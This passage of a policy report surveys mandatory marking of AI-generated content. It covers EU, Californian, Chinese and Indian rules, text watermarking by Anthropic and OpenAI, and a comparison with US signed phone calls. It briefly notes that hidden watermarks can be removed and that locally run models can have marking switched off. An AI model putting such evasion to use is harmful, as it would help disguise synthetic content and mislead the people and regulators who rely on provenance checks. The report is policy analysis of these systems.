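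Refusing unsigned photos would also penalise far more innocent people than refusing unauthenticated bulk email does. Most bulk senders are organisations that can fix their records, but someone whose phone doesn't sign photos can do nothing about it.

Platforms act when AI content annoys their users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Snap stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed and that LinkedIn was testing a "seems like AI slop" button. But such measures can discourage creators from marking AI content, because a marked video may now reach fewer people, whereas an authenticated email is more likely to be delivered. If a platform finds AI videos by their marks, creators can avoid losing viewers by removing the marks. To prevent this, the platform also has to detect unmarked AI content. Substack, for example, has added a detector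 from Pangram that looks for typical AI phrasing and needs no watermark.

The platforms' own rules rely mainly on uploaders' declarations, which are easy to add or omit. YouTube, TikTok and Meta require people to disclose realistic AI-generated content. Google began requiring such disclosure in election advertisements in November 2023, and Meta followed in early 2024.

Advertising is probably the best place for a stricter rule. The platform knows who is paying, reviews advertisements anyway, and can hold one back until the advertiser supplies the missing data. Advertisers also have more reason than ordinary users to fix the problem. The platform would lose some revenue from advertisers who refused, so it may not introduce such a rule without outside pressure.

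### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires providers of AI systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" (quoted by United Nations University) to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

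The fourth paragraph covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The rule for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers under the Act, so it does not require someone who posts a deepfake as a joke to label it.

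The Act does not prescribe a technique. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, gives more detail. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced it on 10 June. Providers who sign the Code commit to combining digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks. They also agree to make the marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a way to detect them, and to test both before releasing a system, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Code encourages but doesn't require them to let users add a visible label.

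Signing makes a company's legal position more predictable. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that, for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and must show in some other way that its method is good enough.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) keeps an updated list, which has 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ByteDance and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list. The total is a poor guide to how much content will carry marks, because the 95 also include Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, and the decisions of a few large developers matter much more.

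Article 50 also does not require social platforms to preserve the marks, look for them or show users the result. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks, but it prescribes no provenance standard. A developer can therefore comply fully with Article 50 by signing a picture, even if a platform removes the manifest on upload. The Code's second layer, the watermark, may survive, but it helps viewers only if someone checks for it.

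### California's rules for the whole chain

California has tried to cover this gap. It passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, extended it to platforms and cameras in 2025, and rewrote parts of it on 30 September 2026. The table lists the current duties.

| From | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer a free tool to check for it |
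| January 2027 | Social, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show it and let users inspect it; do not knowingly remove it |
| January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosure |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Add a hidden disclosure by default |

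Under California's plan, as described in an analysis for the state Legislature, AI developers disclose that content is "fake", device makers disclose that content is "real", and platforms show both disclosures to users. The chairs of the EU working group on marking said that their rules were aligned with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). A developer can therefore build one system for both markets, although California's marking duty does not cover text.

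The September changes extended the law to many more developers. It had applied only to systems with more than one million monthly users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026), but SB 1000 removed this threshold with immediate effect. The bill also removed the duty to offer users a visible label. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system, the time and the item itself, either directly or through a link. A signed manifest can hold all these details, while a watermark could carry the link.

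SB 1000 also lets a developer meet the tool requirement by sending users to another company's checker, if that checker can read the developer's marks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists this among the main changes. The change could reduce the number of separate detectors, because several developers that use SynthID could send people to the same page.

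The law requires the disclosure to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Researchers have removed hidden watermarks almost perfectly, so the requirement's effect will depend heavily on how courts interpret "feasible". The duty on download sites has a similar weakness, since users who run the model themselves can switch the mark off.

### When is a specification "widely adopted"?

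Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), the platform duty applies only to data that complies with or works with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". The law does not name C2PA or define "widely adopted".

There is a strong case that C2PA qualifies, since Google, OpenAI, Adobe and several camera makers use its specification. A reluctant platform could argue that almost no pictures on news sites have a manifest, but that would be a weak defence if its own users upload many AI images that do. IPTC's older metadata field may also qualify. If it does, a platform that reads only one of the two, as LinkedIn and Instagram each seemed to do in March, would fall short.

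SynthID and Apple's Reference Image are less likely to qualify because Google and Apple developed them privately. Platforms could therefore comply by reading metadata and ignoring the watermarks, even though watermarks survive uploads better. The condition spares platforms from supporting every new scheme, but a standard has to spread voluntarily before the law requires platforms to support it. A better standard introduced in 2028 would have to spread while competing with one that platforms were already required to support.

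To preserve the data when it resizes a picture, a platform has to sign a new manifest that records the change and refers to the original, because the old manifest no longer matches the picture. AB 2713 extended the ban on removing this data to files that users download, so a picture should keep its history when someone saves it from one platform and posts it on another.

The platform duty does not cover news sites unless they also run one of the listed types of service, so the law will do little to stop publishers from losing manifests in their own systems.

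The disclosure requirement for cameras and phones, set out in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), applies only to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, and older devices will remain in use for years. The disclosure must give the manufacturer, the device, its version number and the time, but the text does not explicitly require a signature or secure hardware. Many cameras already record most of this information in ordinary metadata that anyone can edit. A manufacturer might argue that adding slightly to that metadata is enough, which would make the disclosure nearly useless as evidence that a picture is real.

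The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, plus the state's legal costs. A large platform could easily afford this, but a court order or bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent. Individual users cannot sue under the Act.

### China and India

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, assign duties to both AI services and platforms. AI services must record the content's origin in the file's metadata and add a visible label where people might otherwise be misled. Platforms must check the metadata and label content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds signs of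 AI. A mandatory national standard specifies the metadata format, so platforms do not have to decide which specifications are widely adopted.

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers with technical measures and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. Losing that protection could cost a platform far more than California's fines, but the risk also gives platforms a reason to label or remove too much.

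### Anthropic and OpenAI begin to mark text

The clearest early effect of the EU law is on text. Methods for watermarking text had existed for years. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces its method to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and to SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic adopted the method only for models launched from August 2026, and says it did so to comply with the AI Act. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Anthropic disclosed the change on a help page instead of promoting it as a feature.

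A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The choices still look random to readers, but someone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern it produces.

A watermark is easier to detect in longer text. As a simplified example, suppose ordinary text matches the key in 50% of word choices and marked text in 60%. With 100 choices, ordinary text will have about 50 matches, give or take 5, and will reach 60 by chance about one time in forty. With 1,000 choices, it will have about 500, give or take 16, and reaching 600 by chance is practically impossible. The watermark can't influence the text where only one word is right, as in much computer code or a book title.

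OpenAI's timing also suggests that the law prompted text watermarking. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was mainly marking images and audio. By October, OpenAI had added a watermark to text, but only in the EU. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Users in countries with no such law therefore get marked text from Anthropic but not from OpenAI.

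Critics object that the marks can stigmatise legitimate uses of AI. Axios gives the example of a communications team that writes a press release and uses Claude only to tidy or translate it. The release could carry an AI mark, and a reader might conclude that a machine had written the whole text.

Anthropic replies that the watermark can only appear in words that Claude chooses. If Claude corrects a few commas in someone's essay, there is probably too little to detect. Anthropic also says that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

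This answers the complaint about proofreading reasonably well, but Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it will therefore submit watermarked English, even though all the ideas and arguments are the researcher's own. People who write in a second language are more likely to be in this position than native speakers. Image files pose a similar problem, because Claude attaches signed metadata to supported types even if it only processed them.

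Limited access to the detector makes this worse. Anthropic offers it to regulators, the media, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses, and plans to expand access. For now, a university may be able to test a student's essay while the student cannot. There are security reasons for limiting access, but institutions that use the detector should at least treat a positive result as a reason to ask how the student used AI, not as proof of cheating.

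### Signed phone calls in the United States

American phone companies provide a longer test of mandatory adoption. Callers can easily fake the number shown on someone's screen, and fraudsters do this to pose as a bank or a neighbour. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which called for the rapid introduction of STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing calls. Phone companies have been deploying these standards for roughly five years, according to the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026).

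The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US communications regulator, describes how call authentication works. The caller's phone company signs a small block of data that travels with the call and contains the caller's number, the company's name and one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block or label the call.

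STIR/SHAKEN resembles C2PA in several ways. One company attaches the signature, others carry it, and another checks it. STIR/SHAKEN also has its own approved certificate authorities, which numbered eleven in April 2026. The signature can be valid even if the caller is a fraudster, because it covers the number and not what the caller says.

In August 2026, a record 54.8% of calls arrived signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), up from 44.5% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and draws its figures from its customers, so they may not represent the whole country. But they suggest that nearly half of calls still arrived unsigned five years after signing became mandatory.

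Many of the missing signatures are lost in transit, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology and a call loses its signature when it crosses an older network. If each of three networks on a route had a 10% chance of being old, about 27% of signed calls would lose their signatures. A later phone company can sign the call again, but it usually can't vouch for a caller it doesn't know. Eight organisations raised the problem of older networks with the FCC, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

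Large carriers have mostly avoided this problem on traffic between themselves. TNS, which supplies call analysis to phone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A fraudster can look for a small carrier with weak checks.

The grades have some value. In August, 1.6% of A-grade calls in the TransNexus data were robocalls, meaning automated calls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. But the phone companies that sign the calls also choose the grades, and some companies grade far too generously. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 71% of signed calls had an A. These companies meet the requirement to sign but make the signature less useful for everyone else.

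Robocalls have fallen somewhat, but it is hard to attribute the drop to the signatures. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports 58.5 billion in 2019 and 52.5 billion in 2025, using data from the call-blocking company YouMail. AARP calls them scam calls, but Digital IT News' *YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December* shows that the 2025 figure covers all robocalls, including wanted ones such as appointment reminders. The total for the twelve months to June 2026 was 48.7 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

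That was the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022. Large carriers already had to sign calls then, so robocalls must have risen again for a while under the same law. In July 2026 they reached their highest monthly level in a year, and 49% of them were telemarketing or suspected scams (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The effect of signing is hard to isolate, because call blocking and prosecutions also changed over these years and there is no comparable country without signing to use as a control. The totals do rule out a dramatic effect. But signing was meant to stop fake numbers, and robocallers can use real ones, so the total number of robocalls is a harsh test of it.

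The first law required companies to sign calls, and the FCC is now trying to make the signatures reliable and visible through stricter rules. In May 2026 it proposed to define the three grades in its own rules, end remaining extensions for companies that have not introduced signing, and cut off those that let illegal calls through. In 2025 it had proposed that when a phone shows a call as A-grade, it should also show the caller's verified name.

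### What a law can add to each role

Laws can most easily increase the number of AI developers that **attach** a signal. There are relatively few large developers, regulators know who they are, and marking another image costs little. The EU rules have already led developers to add text watermarks that they could have added years ago. Quality is the weak point, because a developer can attach a mark that disappears after light editing, or offer a detector that misses some of the developer's own images, as most of the detectors in Indicator's August census did.

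Banning services that carry a file from removing its provenance data addresses a loss that no developer can prevent. California's ban applies only to large platforms and only when they remove data knowingly, so messaging apps for small groups and most publishers' websites can continue to lose manifests. In the phone system, the equivalent weak points were the older networks and small carriers that the rules exempted or hardly reached.

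Requiring platforms to check for provenance data could make the biggest difference, because they have little commercial reason to do it. California's 2027 rule will give them a reason, but they will probably start with the metadata that the law clearly covers. Regulators could use audits like Indicator's to test compliance. Without such audits, a platform could claim to support a standard while missing most of the files that use it.

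Platforms are most likely to do the bare minimum in how they act on or show the result. California requires the information to be clear and conspicuous, but a platform worried about losing viewers has an incentive to use a small grey icon that people must open to see the details. A regulator can measure whether a label appears much more easily than whether anyone understands it. The regulator could set a minimum size and position, as the EU Code does to some extent for deployers' labels, and require platforms to publish how often people see a label and open its details.
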